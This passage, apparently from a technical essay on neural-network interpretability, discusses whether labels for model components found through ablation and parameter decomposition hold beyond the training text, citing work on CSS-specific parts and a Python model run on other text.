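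They measured how much individual connections change the output and whether removing them raises or lowers the loss. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01. A connection's size did not reliably show whether it helped, though some of the largest did help, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to pieces of Chinese characters. Nearly half of the connections they sampled helped on average. The model has 331 million connections of this kind, so tens of millions would remain to be explained, even though the network has only 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference between the parts that parameter decomposition finds.

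"IN promotes 'utions'" is therefore true of the weights, just as "keep in bay" is one of the rules stored in a skip-trigram head. We need text to find out that the connection is useless. But a filter based on training text can't show that a connection is harmless on all inputs, because on an unusual input there may be nothing to outweigh it.

### Beyond the training text

A rank-one part has one description that holds on every input. It adds U(V·a) for any activation a. After the edit, the emoticon part writes towards "o" in proportion to how far the activation points along V, whatever the text. This supports the view that the weights fix the label, but people can hardly use such a label because V is a list of 3,072 numbers. "Punctuation that starts an emoticon" is useful because it describes the text that produces activations along V. The weights of earlier layers determine how active the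 part is on any given text, but the researchers got the emoticon description from examples in the Pile.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such descriptions should combine across inputs. A decomposition could have a separate part for every training text, each of which reproduces the model's output on its own text and is otherwise switched off. This would be a lookup table, with no relation to how the model works. Their ablations rule it out by switching on parts made for other texts, which then interfere. If a decomposition survives these ablations, one can combine the parts needed for two inputs and still get the right output on both. This is a good reason to expect one description to cover all the text used in training, provided the decomposition is robust enough. It is a much weaker reason to expect that description to cover new kinds of text, because adversarial ablation changes the weights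 but not the text, and the network that estimates importance could make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

Vigouroux and Sharkey came closest to testing labels on different text. They extracted the parts of a network that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Removing a few CSS-specific parts damaged predictions on CSS but not on other languages. One of these parts is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. The labels of these parts can therefore mention CSS and still be correct on other text. However, the researchers also used general text from the Pile in the decomposition, so this shows only that the labels hold across the kinds of text used there.

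Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave open whether their rules hold on a different distribution. They ran the Python model on English stories and French Wikipedia, where its loss rose from 2.34 to 3.70 and 4.50 respectively, but only to check that their Python sample resembled the model's training data. They could score the existing rules on that text too. If the weight for "import" and "from" still mattered only at those words, its label would hold beyond the text used to derive it. If the weight also mattered at French words, the label would need the qualifier "in Python code".
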